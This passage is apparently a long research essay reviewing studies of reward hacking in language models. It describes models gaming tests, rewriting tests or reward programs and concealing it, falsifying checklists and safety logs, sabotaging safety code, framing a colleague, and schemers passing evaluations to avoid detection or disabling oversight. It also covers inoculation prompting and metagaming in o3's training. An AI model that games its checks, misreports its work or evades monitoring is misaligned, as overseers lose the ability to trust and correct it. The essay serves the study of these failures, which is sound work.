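Fitness-seekers vary too, as Redwood Research's essay explains. One might pursue reward for the whole episode, while another pursues only the reward that reinforces its current action. The two behave alike if there is a single reward at the end. But suppose there are several rewards, and the training algorithm discounts later ones by 10 per cent per step of delay. An agent that maximises reward for the episode will choose two points in ten steps' time over one point now. An agent that seeks reinforcement of its current action will take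 the one point, because the discount reduces the two later points to about 0.7. A third kind pursues influence in deployment and would give up reward to get it.

All these agents might behave the same way in training. The table shows how they could differ elsewhere, assuming each understands its situation and acts consistently.

| What the AI wants | If developers truthfully offer it control of its reward in a sealed test | Once deployed, if it expects no further training |
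|---|---|---|
| Reward in the current episode | Sets its reward to the maximum | Uncertain, but it may act as if it were still in training |
| Influence in deployment | Refuses if tampering would stop developers from deploying it | Tries to keep its influence |
| A long-term goal | Refuses for the same reason | Pursues the goal, perhaps by disabling oversight |
| Several narrower things | Depends on which drives the offer activates | Continues to follow whichever drives the situation activates |

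The sealed test works only if the AI believes the offer. An AI that wants reward might suspect that developers will stop it as soon as it tampers and then train it not to tamper.

### Why a wrong test counts against the intended motive

Real graders make mistakes, so the motive that developers intend is not among the maximally fit motives. In the date-parsing example, an agent that wants working code scores nine, while a reward-seeker, a schemer and a kludge with a strong drive to pass tests all score ten.

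This disadvantage is larger when such mistakes are more common. The earlier estimate that the agent would adopt the wrong reading after about 270 updates assumed that it faced the wrong test every time. If only one task in fifty has such a test, and a single parameter determines whether the agent follows the tests or the user in all its tasks, the same shift takes about 13,500 updates. If no test is wrong, the rewards don't push the agent away from following the user.

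Mistakes may also take effect late in training. In Geodesic's model, an agent can solve 80 per cent of its tasks properly but can always get full reward by cheating. If it starts out equally likely to try either approach, it learns to cheat. If cheating starts out rare enough, it first learns to do the tasks properly, but with enough further training it still ends up cheating, because cheating always earns more. When Geodesic simulated learning from small samples, some runs that were expected to avoid cheating throughout training happened to try it early and then learned it.

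Mallen and Shlegeris treat lower fitness as evidence against the intended motive, but don't think it rules that motive out. Training may stop before selection has finished, or the fitter motives may never appear. Developers can also reduce that disadvantage by correcting the tests, or by telling the model that exploiting them during training is acceptable (inoculation prompting).

### What decides between equally fit motives

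Pretraining affects which motives the feedback can select at the start, and may affect whose reward an AI wants. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward* notes that people usually write about an AI as a single entity with a model name, and that companies may train every copy to have the same character. A model might therefore want reward for all its copies, in all episodes.

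Some kinds of training would work against a model's desire for reward for all its copies. For example, developers can ask a model, in a separate episode, to confess to any cheating and reward it for honesty. A model that wants reward for all its copies might hide a trick so that other copies can keep using it, and would then score badly on the confession. Training could then narrow the motive to the current episode, or teach the model to conceal the broader motive until training ends.

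For near-future models that seek reward, the essay gives a 55 per cent chance that they seek it only in the current episode. It gives a 25 per cent chance that they seek reward beyond the episode and protect that motive from training, and a 20 per cent chance that they seek it beyond the episode but don't protect the motive. These are tentative personal judgements.

Simplicity favours both fitness-seekers and schemers, because one general motive, such as wanting reward, can guide behaviour on every task, whereas a kludge needs many drives. Training may also favour motives that require less reasoning. A schemer has to consider whether earning reward still serves its long-term goal. If the answer is always yes during training, this reasoning takes time without improving the score, so training may remove it and leave a motive to seek reward. A simple habit can be even faster than reasoning about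 how to get reward.

Brown and Young's results suggest that early training can also leave lasting preferences, so developers cannot safely assume that later training will replace them. Barzdukas and colleagues built a model that illustrates this difficulty, using tasks labelled with years from 2024 to 2027. Training on the 2025 tasks improved the model's performance on them, but it continued to underperform on the 2026 and 2027 tasks. Further training on the 2026 tasks corrected its performance on those but did not improve it on the 2027 tasks. An AI that treated each new period as different from its training could behave well on everything developers had trained it on and badly on tasks from later periods.

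Developers also exert selection pressure when they test models and retrain or discard those that behave badly. An AI that wants reward only in the current episode has no reason to care whether developers deploy it, so it may reveal its motive in a test. A schemer does care about being deployed, which gives it a reason to pass. If developers repeatedly train away the motives their tests detect, they may be left with models whose motives the tests cannot detect.

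The behavioural selection model also leaves out reflection, which Mallen later acknowledged could be the dominant influence on an AI's motives. An AI that thinks for a long time about its goals might change them without a change to its weights. For example, an AI that wants reward in the current episode might decide that the boundary between episodes is arbitrary and start to care about reward in all of them. Mallen also expects motives to change during deployment as AIs gain better memory and communicate more with each other. He compares this to human culture, which accounts for many human desires that natural selection doesn't explain.

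### When varied training favours thinking about reward

*Physics of RL*, which appeared in March 2026, tries to put numbers on part of this process. Its toy model, described earlier, treats the average reward on a task as

R = p s_R + (1 − p) s_L

Here p is the share of attempts in which the AI reasons about reward, s_R is the success rate of those attempts, and s_L is the success rate of attempts that rely on task-specific skills. Training changes all three, and each skill improves faster when the AI uses it more.

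Reasoning about reward usually starts out rare, so how common it becomes depends on how fast it spreads compared with how fast the task-specific skill improves. If it helps at first, it becomes more common, but the skill improves as well. Once the skill succeeds just as often, reasoning about reward has no further advantage and stops spreading.

A simplified calculation shows how more tasks can change the result. Suppose reasoning about reward raises the success rate by ten percentage points, and this advantage lasts for 2,700 updates before the task-specific skills catch up. The learning rate is 0.4, and each update includes one attempt at each task. Suppose also that everything the AI learns about when to reason about reward transfers fully to every other task, while task-specific skills do not transfer at all.

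| Attempts that involve reasoning about reward at the start | Updates for these to reach half of all attempts, with one task | Tasks needed to reach half within 2,700 updates |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,700 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 25,000 | 10 |
| 0.01% | 250,000 | 93 |

*Physics of RL* defines "critical diversity" as the smallest number of tasks at which reasoning about reward wins. This number grows roughly tenfold each time the starting share falls by a factor of ten. In the essay's own calculations, critical diversity plotted against the starting share is approximately a straight line on logarithmic axes, which is the scaling law its subtitle refers to.

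A similar pattern appeared in simulations with up to 10,000 different tasks, where transfer between two tasks depended on their similarity. The simulations still assumed that reasoning about reward helped on average and transferred at least as well as the task-specific skills. The author also rescaled some of them to keep the number of tasks manageable, so only the slopes of the lines are meaningful, and the results can't be used to predict how many tasks a real model would need.

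The model's main conclusion may not be specific to reward. One reader pointed out that arithmetic also transfers well between tasks, and doing arithmetic is not reward-seeking. The equations would apply equally to any rare skill that helps on many tasks. They support the idea that varied training favours general skills, but it is an assumption that training would favour reasoning about reward in particular.

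The model also doesn't specify what an AI has in mind when it reasons about reward. The AI might be thinking about what the grader wants, what will change its weights, or a number in the computer's memory, and these are different targets.

The author proposes testing the mathematical model on small language models. Researchers would choose tasks on which reasoning about reward helps, and fine-tune a language model until it reasons that way at a known rate. They would first train it on each task separately to see whether the behaviour spreads as the equations predict. Then they would train it on many tasks together to see whether reward-seeking can become dominant from a lower starting rate.

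### Reward-seekers or mixtures?

The case for expecting reward-seekers is strongest when graders make frequent and varied errors, because predicting the grader is a single skill that works on every task. Language models also start out with information about graders, and researchers have found reasoning about graders in models such as OpenAI's o3.

However, an AI that wants a high score must still learn how to get one. To debug a program, a reward-seeker needs the same programming skills as any other agent. If an AI has already learned that careful debugging works, also thinking that it will earn reward may make no difference. A reader of *Physics of RL* suggested that narrower drives could make the best strategies easier to find and learn, because they direct attention to the relevant features of each task. The CoinRun agent learned to run right, which worked in every training level and required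 no knowledge of rewards.

The evidence from simple agents favours mixtures of goals, since the agents' preferences reflected several features and several stages of training. These agents had no concept of a grader, however, so they are weak evidence about whether a language model would use one. The toy models show that training could select for reward-seeking under some conditions, but researchers have not yet measured whether those conditions hold when large models are trained.

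A real model may well combine the two, with a desire for reward as one part of a messy mix of drives. More training on varied tasks with faulty graders might then increase that desire's influence.

How strongly an AI wants reward would matter most when it gained a new way to affect its score, such as write access to the program that calculates its reward. An agent that wants reward has a reason to change that program, even if it has never done anything similar, whereas one that only has a habit of fitting its code to faulty tests may leave the program alone.

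## Gaming the task and tampering with the signal

A coding agent can earn a score it doesn't deserve by exploiting its tests or by interfering with them. Suppose the date-parsing agent knows that the user wants the day first but that the faulty tenth test expects the month first. If it puts the month first to pass the test, it is gaming the specification, because it leaves the tests unchanged and submits a function the user doesn't want. If it rewrites the test so that every function passes, it is tampering with the process that produces the signal. People call both reward hacking, as Amodei and colleagues did in 2016.

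The two terms describe what an agent does, and the same act can have several explanations.

| What the agent does | Kind of behaviour | What could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Puts the month first to pass the faulty test | Specification gaming | A habit, or a wish for passed tests, approval or a high number in the log |
| Rewrites the faulty test so that any function passes | Tampering | The same |
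| Corrects the faulty test without permission, so that it expects the day first | Tampering | A wish for working code |
| Enters a huge score in the log | Tampering | A wish for a high number, or for something that a high number would help it get |

An agent can therefore tamper without wanting reward, and an agent that wants reward will behave perfectly well if all its tests are right.

The standard formal definition of reward hacking leaves out motive too. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, compare a proxy reward, which training uses, with the true reward. They call a proxy unhackable if raising the expected proxy return can never lower the expected true return. A proxy is hackable, then, if there are two policies π and π′ such that

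J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

If π puts the day first and π′ puts the month first, moving from π to π′ raises the test score from nine to ten but lowers the number of formats the function reads correctly from ten to nine. The definition depends only on how scores compare, so it applies even to a policy that cannot represent reward.

### Does gaming show that a model wants reward?

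Turner claimed in his essay on reward that training would not produce systems that mainly pursue the signal for its own sake, for example by overwriting the reward function or searching for whatever input their reward model scores highest. Many readers concluded that he had been wrong because language models often game their tests. In his December 2025 follow-up, Turner replied that his essay was about a different behaviour. A model that hardcodes the answers to its tests is engaged in specification gaming, which means it has found an unintended solution to the task. Turner wrote that researchers had so far observed almost nothing but specification gaming.

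The strongest reply is that gaming a test already means pursuing the evaluation over the outcome. If a model knows the user wants a general function and hardcodes the answers anyway, it has put passing the tests ahead of writing working code. The user is no better off if the model cares about passing tests rather than about a number in a log.

Some gaming also comes close to Turner's definition of a reward optimiser, an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained a language model on 103 coding problems whose tests they had deliberately made wrong. The model could pass these tests by cheating, but not by writing a correct function. In the runs where it learned to cheat, it did so in nearly every attempt by the end of training.

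Turner could answer that these models had merely learned a habit, since every cheat earned reward directly. But his definition concerns choices, whatever mechanism produces them, so a sufficiently general habit would count. The disagreement is therefore partly about how far the preference extends. A model that cheats on 103 similar problems might not cheat on an unfamiliar task. Turner's published forecast also requires the system to try to influence the signal itself.

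If a model understands what the user wants, gaming the task is good evidence that the model is not pursuing that outcome, but it doesn't show what the model is pursuing instead.

One reader of Turner's follow-up mentioned a harder case to classify. Someone told an AI to minimise the time a function took, and the AI overwrote the timer to show zero. The AI tampered with the measurement, but the instruction mentioned time, so it might have been trying to satisfy the letter of the request rather than to get reward.

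### From flattery to tampering

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model that had learned to game easy tasks would go on to tamper with its reward. They trained a language model on a series of tasks that it could game, each calling for worse behaviour than the one before. McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, later rebuilt the series with only small changes and describe each task:

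- **Political sycophancy.** Users describe their political views and then ask a question. The model earns reward by agreeing with them. (The rebuilt version used philosophical views.)
- **Flattery.** A user asks for a rating of some bad poems, which are for an application to graduate school. The model earns reward by praising them.
- **Checklist, in two versions.** An expensive experiment is already running, and the model has not done some of the checks assigned to it. It earns reward by making the checklist look complete.
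- **Reward tampering.** The user asks how many training episodes the model has completed, which none of the files show. The folder contains a mock copy of the program that calculates the model's reward, and a test that detects changes to that program.

Denison and colleagues trained the model on every task except the last. The model then altered the reward program in 45 of 32,768 attempts, or about one in 730. In 7 of those cases it also altered the test so that nobody would notice. Turner gives a figure of 8 in about 33,000, which may count only some of the cases.

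A model that had not trained on the earlier tasks never altered the program in 100,000 attempts. At the trained model's rate, it would have done so about 137 times, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Denison and colleagues also retrained a model not to game the early tasks, which made tampering rarer but did not eliminate it. Adding ordinary harmlessness training to the series did not prevent tampering either.

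Turner reads the low rate as support for his view, because the model could see a plainly editable reward program and almost always left it alone. A model that wanted reward above everything and understood what the files did should have changed the program nearly every time. But the experiment also shows that rewarding flattery and false checklists can produce a new and more serious kind of misbehaviour. It can't show how often this would happen by accident, because the researchers designed each task to lead to the next.

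### Tampering by later models

When McKee-Reid and colleagues repeated the training with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, it never tampered. In two of the three runs, it gamed the tasks too rarely to supply enough examples for the next stage. The researchers then collected training examples by showing the model its score after each attempt and letting it reflect and try again, up to five times. In two of three runs with this method, the trained model very occasionally rewrote its reward program.

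Reflection, in which a model sees its score and tries again, had a large effect even without training. GPT-4o-mini never falsified the harder checklist in 10,000 single attempts, but did so in 2 per cent of trials with reflection. For more capable models, reflection raised the rate from nearly zero to as much as 97 per cent. A model that finds no hack in single attempts may therefore still find one if it can work out from its scores what the grader rewards. But reflection alone did not lead GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini to tamper with the reward program.

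More recent experiments produce tampering much more readily. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* describes a coding environment in which Qwen3-4B, a small open model, learns to hack by overwriting the tests that evaluate it. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), tampering with files is the only available hack, so comparing the files before and after an attempt reveals any hacking. Models that learned to hack there also hacked in domains they had not trained on.

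In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (June 2026), Yudelson and Ivanov trained two large open models, GPT-OSS 120b and Kimi K2.5, on coding tasks with many different loopholes. They did not tell the models about the loopholes. In one environment, they expected the varied tests to rule out any hack that worked everywhere. GPT-OSS got round the tests by replacing a program they relied on with a dummy that always reported success. This is tampering, so Turner's description of the evidence as almost pure specification gaming is now out of date.

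His claim about motive has held up better. Yudelson and Ivanov would have expected models with a general drive for reward to do better wherever they could manipulate a score. Instead, the models improved mostly on tasks that resembled the training or had an obvious scoring rule. In a maze task, the models could have searched the files for the reward function and exploited it. They seldom looked, though they did exploit it the few times they found it. Yudelson and Ivanov's best guess is that the models learned a set of tricks and a slight preference for using them. They add that longer or better training might have produced a stronger drive.

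In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for the testing organisation METR, concluded that the agents seemed to want mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked, not to steal the answers. This suggests that they were pursuing a passing score, but it doesn't show whether they wanted it for its own sake.

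### When hacking leads to wider misbehaviour

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a language model to write insecure code without warning the user could make it give harmful or deceptive answers on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. The model had learned from ready-made examples, so the study did not show whether reinforcement learning with a faulty grader could have a similar effect.

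In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) reported that it could. They taught a pretrained Anthropic model about some ways to cheat on coding tests, either by training it on synthetic documents or by describing the tricks in its instructions. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own model training, choosing tasks on which the tricks worked.

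*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom) lists three tricks on the border between gaming and tampering, of which only the third is clearly tampering. A submitted program could return an object that counts as equal to anything, and so pass every comparison. It could exit with a code that signals success before the tests had checked anything. Or it could change the testing software's report so that a failure appeared as a pass.

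As the model learned to cheat, its behaviour became worse on tests unrelated to coding scores. When the researchers asked about its goals, half of its responses contained reasoning about pretending to be aligned. When they had it work on the code of a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the code 12 per cent of the time. It also cooperated with people who had harmful aims.

A desire for reward does not easily explain the sabotage, because the sabotage earned no reward. The model seems to have learned something about what kind of AI it was. If it already associated cheating with untrustworthy AI systems, rewarding it for cheating could have strengthened other behaviour it associated with them. The experiment is therefore evidence that gaming a task can change what a model pursues, but it is little evidence that the model comes to pursue the signal.

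Ordinary safety training with chat-style prompts made the model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved as an agent. Three other measures were effective: preventing the model from cheating, making the safety training more varied, and changing what the instructions said about cheating.

### Permitting the hack

The last of these is inoculation prompting. Developers tell the model during training that it may do what they don't want it to learn, then leave this permission out when they use the model. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) uses a range of instructions. The most permissive asks the model to hack whenever it can, because this will help researchers find flaws in their tests, and adds that hacking counts as "helpful, aligned behavior in this case". Another tells the model that its only goal is to pass the grading script. The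 strictest forbids hacking and says that only dangerously misaligned AIs would do it.

In MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiment, instructions that permitted cheating reduced the model's final misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent, even though it cheated in over 99 per cent of attempts. The grader rewarded cheating with or without permission, but the model generalised differently depending on the instructions. The reward function therefore can't by itself determine what a model learns to pursue.

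The policy-gradient rule suggests how this might happen. Suppose a model's tendency to cheat depends on two weights. D stands for disregarding what the user wants, and F for following instructions. If the instructions forbid cheating, the tendency is D − F, and if they permit it, the tendency is F. Both weights start at zero, so the model cheats half the time either way. One rewarded cheat, at the learning rate of 0.4 used earlier, has these effects:

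| Instruction during training | Change in D | Change in F | Later chance of acting against a user's wishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating is forbidden | +0.2 | −0.2 | 0.60 |
| Cheating is permitted | 0 | +0.2 | 0.45 |

The last column applies D − F to a new task, where the user would object to what the model is considering. The same act and the same reward make the model less obedient in one case and more obedient in the other. A real network may not contain two weights this neat, and the example assumes that they also affect other tasks. The example illustrates only that the instructions help determine what is active when the model acts, and therefore what the update can strengthen.

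Permission also changes how a model behaves during training, for instance by making it cheat sooner, so the models compared in MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiment did not learn from identical attempts. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate answers it is given. They changed the prompts and kept the answers the same.

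In one test, they trained a small model on solutions that hardcoded the answer to a visible test. When the training prompts asked for code that would work only on that test, the model later wrote more correct solutions and fewer hardcoded ones than a model trained with ordinary prompts. With two of their four inoculation prompts, the model became better at the task than it was before training, although every training example was a hack. Unrelated instructions, such as a ban on a particular programming language, worked much worse.

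Prompts that were better at bringing out the unwanted behaviour before training were usually better at preventing the model from learning it. Across four of the settings, the correlation ranged from 0.57 to 0.90. The method could also be sensitive to small changes in wording. In an experiment on flattery, changing the prompt "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to begin with "Respond" instead of "Behave" made it much less effective.

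Jose and Stastny tried to give a model the same permission in advance. They trained it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. Afterwards, the model's responses described hacking favourably and defended this view in debate. But when they trained it to hack, it became more misaligned than a model that had not been trained on the documents. Scores on their combined misalignment measure ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without the documents. An inoculation prompt in the original setting kept the scores close to those of models that never learned to hack.

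A model's stated opinion of hacking is therefore a poor predictor of how hacking will change it. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents failed because they had to override an existing association between hacking and misalignment. When Jose and Stastny instead used documents to create a new association between hacking and particular ethical views, models that learned to hack adopted those views.

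### Why the results differ

Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the Anthropic experiment with open models. The models usually learned to hack, but their misalignment was inconsistent. One of the worst models framed an innocent human colleague for misconduct in 65 per cent of trials, because this would expand its role, but gave misaligned answers to only 2.5 per cent of general questions. Its average across the tests was 12.8 per cent, and most other models that learned to hack scored lower.

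Golechha and colleagues also found no clear benefit from inoculation prompting. On two tests, the highest rates of misalignment came from models trained with inoculation prompts. Their evidence is weaker than Jose and Stastny's because they ran each prompt only once, on a model with 7 billion parameters, while Jose and Stastny ran each condition five times on a model with 70 billion. Golechha and colleagues also penalised their model for moving too far from its starting point. They later suspected that this penalty reduced misalignment in general, which left less for inoculation to prevent.

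Yudelson and Ivanov found almost no misalignment beyond the hacking itself. Their models scored about zero for misalignment on the tests from the Anthropic experiment, except that Kimi sometimes failed one test both before and after training. Fine-tuning the models on insecure code did make them broadly misaligned, so they were not immune to misalignment.

One possible reason is that nobody had told these models about the hacks. Synthetic documents may teach a model to think of reward hacking as a single trait and associate it with a malicious character. Without the documents, the model may learn separate tricks that it doesn't associate with malice. Jose and Stastny found misalignment without using documents, but their instructions described the hacks, so their result is compatible with this explanation.

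The variety of hacks might also affect misalignment, but researchers disagree about the direction. Golechha and colleagues suspected that their models had memorised three tricks. They expected a greater variety to force a model to learn a general tendency to seek reward, which would make it more misaligned. Yudelson and Ivanov used a greater variety and found less misalignment. They suggest that a model may develop an identity as a cheat when one trick always works, but learn a collection of techniques when it needs many. They acknowledge that they thought of this explanation after seeing the results, and that too little training would explain the results equally well.

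They also tried the opposite of inoculation. Partway through training, they began telling the model that hacking was a sign of a broken and unsafe AI, while still rewarding the hacks. In the two-weight example, this should make the model more willing to defy users. The model hacked less briefly, then returned to its old rate without becoming misaligned, and its reasoning never mentioned the warning. The model may have learned to ignore the warning, in which case the weights for obeying or defying it would have been inactive and the reward could not have changed them.

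These results don't establish how often hacking leads to wider misbehaviour, and the published experiments may overstate the frequency. A reader of Yudelson and Ivanov's post said that several earlier attempts to produce the effect had failed and were never published.

### Misalignment that depends on the prompt

Inoculation may also leave some of the unwanted behaviour that ordinary tests don't find. In another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on insecure code with an instruction that described the model as a malicious, evil assistant. The model behaved well without that instruction, but became misaligned again when they told it that it was evil, or merely that it wrote insecure code.

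Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that harmless prompts could have the same effect. A model inoculated in this way gave misaligned answers when instructed to be truthful. The same prompts did not have this effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

In another experiment, training examples made GPT-4.1 identify itself as Hitler in 31 per cent of responses to a question about its name. To inoculate the model, the researchers added an instruction to the examples to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. After training, most of the resulting models gave that answer in 1 per cent of responses or fewer when the instruction was absent, but almost every time when it was present. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters often brought the answer back.

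The toy robot described earlier shows how this could happen. Its updates strengthened the weight for a blue wall because the wall was there when the robot earned its reward. The wording of an inoculation prompt is likewise present whenever the model earns reward for the unwanted behaviour, so training can tie the behaviour to the wording as well as to the permission it gives. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) supports this account. Suppressed behaviour returned most strongly under prompts that put the network into an internal state similar to the one the inoculation prompt produced. This similarity predicted a prompt's effect better than comparisons of the text alone.

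Other remedies had the same weakness. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 90 per cent insecure code and 10 per cent ordinary helpful answers. The model gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4 per cent of standard questions, but to 25 per cent of the same questions when the prompt asked for the answer in a code format.

These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, often on answers that another model or a person had written. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts, which seems to reduce later misalignment. After GPT-4.1 learned to give false answers to trivia questions using examples it had written itself, it gave misaligned answers 11.6 per cent of the time under the inoculation prompt, compared with 21.6 per cent when another model had written the examples. It gave no misaligned answers under harmless or opposite prompts. Including the model's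 reasoning in the training examples also made misaligned answers less common but did not eliminate them.

Dubiński and colleagues still consider inoculation worthwhile, because it often removes misbehaviour under ordinary prompts and makes it rarer under others. But developers who use it need to test their models with prompts that resemble the training instructions, including prompts that forbid the behaviour those instructions allowed.

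## Measuring which target a language model pursues

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning can be ambiguous about what they pursue. While working on a program, a model might write, "To get higher reward, I should do X." In his December 2025 follow-up, Turner listed four things that such a sentence could mean. The model might be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well. It might be repeating a pattern from training text in which AIs reason about reward. It might want reward as a means to something else. Or it might want reward for its own sake, a motive that Turner had argued training would not produce.

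A model could write the sentence and do X under any of these readings. The readings predict different behaviour only if X stops earning reward. For example, X might be putting the day first in the date-parsing task, as the user wants, and the model might then learn that the grader rewards putting the month first.

| What lies behind the sentence | What the model does after the change |
|---|---|
| "Reward" is a loose word for doing well | Still puts the day first |
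| The model is repeating a pattern | Probably still puts the day first |
| It wants reward as a means to something else | Puts the month first |
| It wants reward for its own sake | Puts the month first |

The second row is uncertain because a model that imitates the AIs it has read about might copy their actions as well as their words. The last two rows are the same, so this kind of test can show that a model follows its grader but not why.

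Written reasoning can also omit a model's attention to the grader. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that two partly trained versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 wrote about graders in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent. So in at least 7 per cent of transcripts, the model aimed at the grader without writing about it.

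### Reasoning about graders during o3's training

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) tracks this reasoning through part of the reinforcement learning that produced o3, by comparing checkpoints (copies of the model saved at different points in training). This stage came before any safety training and aimed only to make the model more capable.

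In tabletop games, "metagaming" means choosing a move using knowledge from outside the game. Schoen and Nitishinskaya use the word for reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story in the prompt. In one test, a late checkpoint had to do an impossible programming task, and its reasoning discussed whether hidden tests would catch its workaround. In another, it had to give a safety board a copy of survey answers it had already submitted in private. Its reasoning discussed lying, then the risk that a hidden evaluation might compare the two versions.

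The model wrote that it might be in an alignment test in 2 per cent of alignment-test transcripts before this stage of training and 20.6 per cent after it, although the stage included no alignment tasks. It never wrote this on capability tests. Metagaming in general increased on both kinds of test, including on hard engineering problems.

In a test called Log Falsification, where an agent can falsify safety records to avoid a penalty, metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same, so the model wasn't simply writing more. The increase also depended on the prompt. In one version of a question-answering test, the prompt warned that a high score would block the model's deployment, and in another that a low score would. Reasoning about being evaluated increased over training only in the first version, where the model had a reason to do badly on purpose.

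As training went on, the model also searched its files for a grader more often and increasingly used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whatever might be judging it. The researchers had to read a great many transcripts to notice these words, and a search for "reward" would have missed much of the reasoning.

In the survey test, the model metagamed more over time, reasoning about a growing range of things that might earn reward, but it misbehaved about as often at the end as at the start. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also found no sign of the malicious character that appears in experiments on emergent misalignment.

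Safety training had mixed effects. Between the late checkpoint and the released model, metagaming on the impossible programming task fell only from 62.1 to 58.3 per cent of transcripts. On the test that gave the model a reason to do badly, metagaming rose from 23.5 to 54.5 per cent and misaligned actions from 1.7 to 10.8 per cent. On Log Falsification, metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent and misaligned actions from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. The model may have learned to be honest for good reasons, or it may still have reasoned about graders without writing this down, and the transcripts would look the same either way.

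Such reasoning is rare in ordinary use. OpenAI confirmed metagaming in about 0.01 per cent of conversations in a sample of its staff's recent coding sessions, and in about 0.03 per cent of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic.

### Are the transcripts being read correctly?

One critic objected that the definition of metagaming depends on what the prompt's author considers part of the task, which the model can't see. Someone who sets a programming task may think of the grading as separate from it. Someone else may write almost the same prompt and expect the model to consider how its work will be assessed, since that is part of doing a good job. To work out which of these the author expects, the model has to reason about who wrote the prompt and why, and this reasoning may itself count as metagaming.

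The critic examined a transcript in which the late checkpoint had to decide whether a quoted test question was "part of a process by which developers oversee your behavior". The phrase is ambiguous, and the model tried to resolve the ambiguity by recalling which dataset the question came from. The critic had used much the same method to find the expected answer, and couldn't work out what the model should have done instead.

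One of the researchers replied that they had published this transcript to show how tangled the reasoning can become, and that they had never described metagaming as misaligned in itself. He agreed that the field needs better definitions but thought some cases were clear enough, such as when a model decides not to cheat because a monitor might be watching, even though nothing in its task mentions a monitor. He also warned that the reasoning is often so long and messy that it fits several incompatible explanations of why the model acted.

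The critic made a more useful distinction between reflexes and flexible pursuit. A reflex is a habit that earned reward in training and persists when it no longer works. The critic's example was the prose style of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The model can accept that a user dislikes one of its stock phrases, explain why the phrase fails, and then use it again. A model flexibly pursuing approval would change its style when it learned that the style annoyed its judge. Training on the same grader can produce either behaviour, but only flexible pursuit involves choosing actions for their expected results.

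Researchers on the project also ran a toy test like the earlier example, in which a model was asked for an odd number but answered 4 because a hint suggested that the grader rewarded even numbers. Across different wordings, the late checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early checkpoint or the released o3. It even followed the hint when the researchers wrote it in Brainfuck, a programming language known for being extremely hard to read.

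In some runs, the model still followed the hint after the researchers stated that doing so would be misaligned, or that people would review any transcript where it did so. In some of these runs, the model concluded that the threat of review was a bluff. Simple confusion is therefore an unlikely explanation. But a prompt that contains both an instruction and a conspicuous hint is odd, and it may be unclear which of them its author meant the model to follow. The researchers took the results to show which interpretation the model leaned towards.

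### Two copies with opposite beliefs

A cleaner test would change what a model believes about its grader without putting anything suspicious in the prompt. Højmark and colleagues first stated the conflicting preferences in the prompt, but found that models could recognise the test and respond in ways that would look like loyalty to users. One model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, also treated the conflict as a test and wrote its code in the style that users preferred.

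They therefore instilled the beliefs through further training on synthetic documents, the technique that Marks and colleagues had used to teach a model about the biases of reward models. The documents imitated news articles, style guides, training manuals and minutes of company meetings. They described the preferences of four authorities:

- the automated grader that scores OpenAI's models during reinforcement learning
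- the worldwide community of people who use language models to write code
- OpenAI's leadership, standing in for the developer
- European Union law, in the form of an invented regulation on code style

The researchers expected EU law to matter least to a model writing code, so they used it as a control. The preferences concerned three style choices with no right answer: list comprehensions or for-loops, single or double quotation marks, and whether code should handle errors gracefully or stop as soon as one occurs.

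None of the documents showed an AI acting on these preferences, so the models could not simply have imitated what they read. Such imitation was a possible explanation of Marks and colleagues' results.

### Why one belief is not enough

The researchers first tried changing beliefs about one authority at a time. This failed on models they had trained to please a particular authority, because the models' style shifted by about the same amount whichever authority the documents described. The models' reasoning showed why. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required list comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must support EU law, and so wrote comprehensions.

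Højmark and colleagues call this belief transfer. A model whose only goal is to help users might reasonably infer that graders reward what users like. The remedy is to teach the model opposite preferences for the grader and users at the same time. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers comprehensions while users prefer loops, and a second copy learns the reverse.

A simplified formula shows what this achieves. Suppose the log-odds that a model writes a comprehension are

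b + g × s_G + u × s_U

The log-odds of an event with probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), so they are zero at 50 per cent and positive above it. The term b is the model's baseline tendency to use comprehensions, while g and u are the influence of the grader and of users. Each s is +1 if the model believes the corresponding party, the grader or users, prefers comprehensions and −1 if it believes that party prefers loops.

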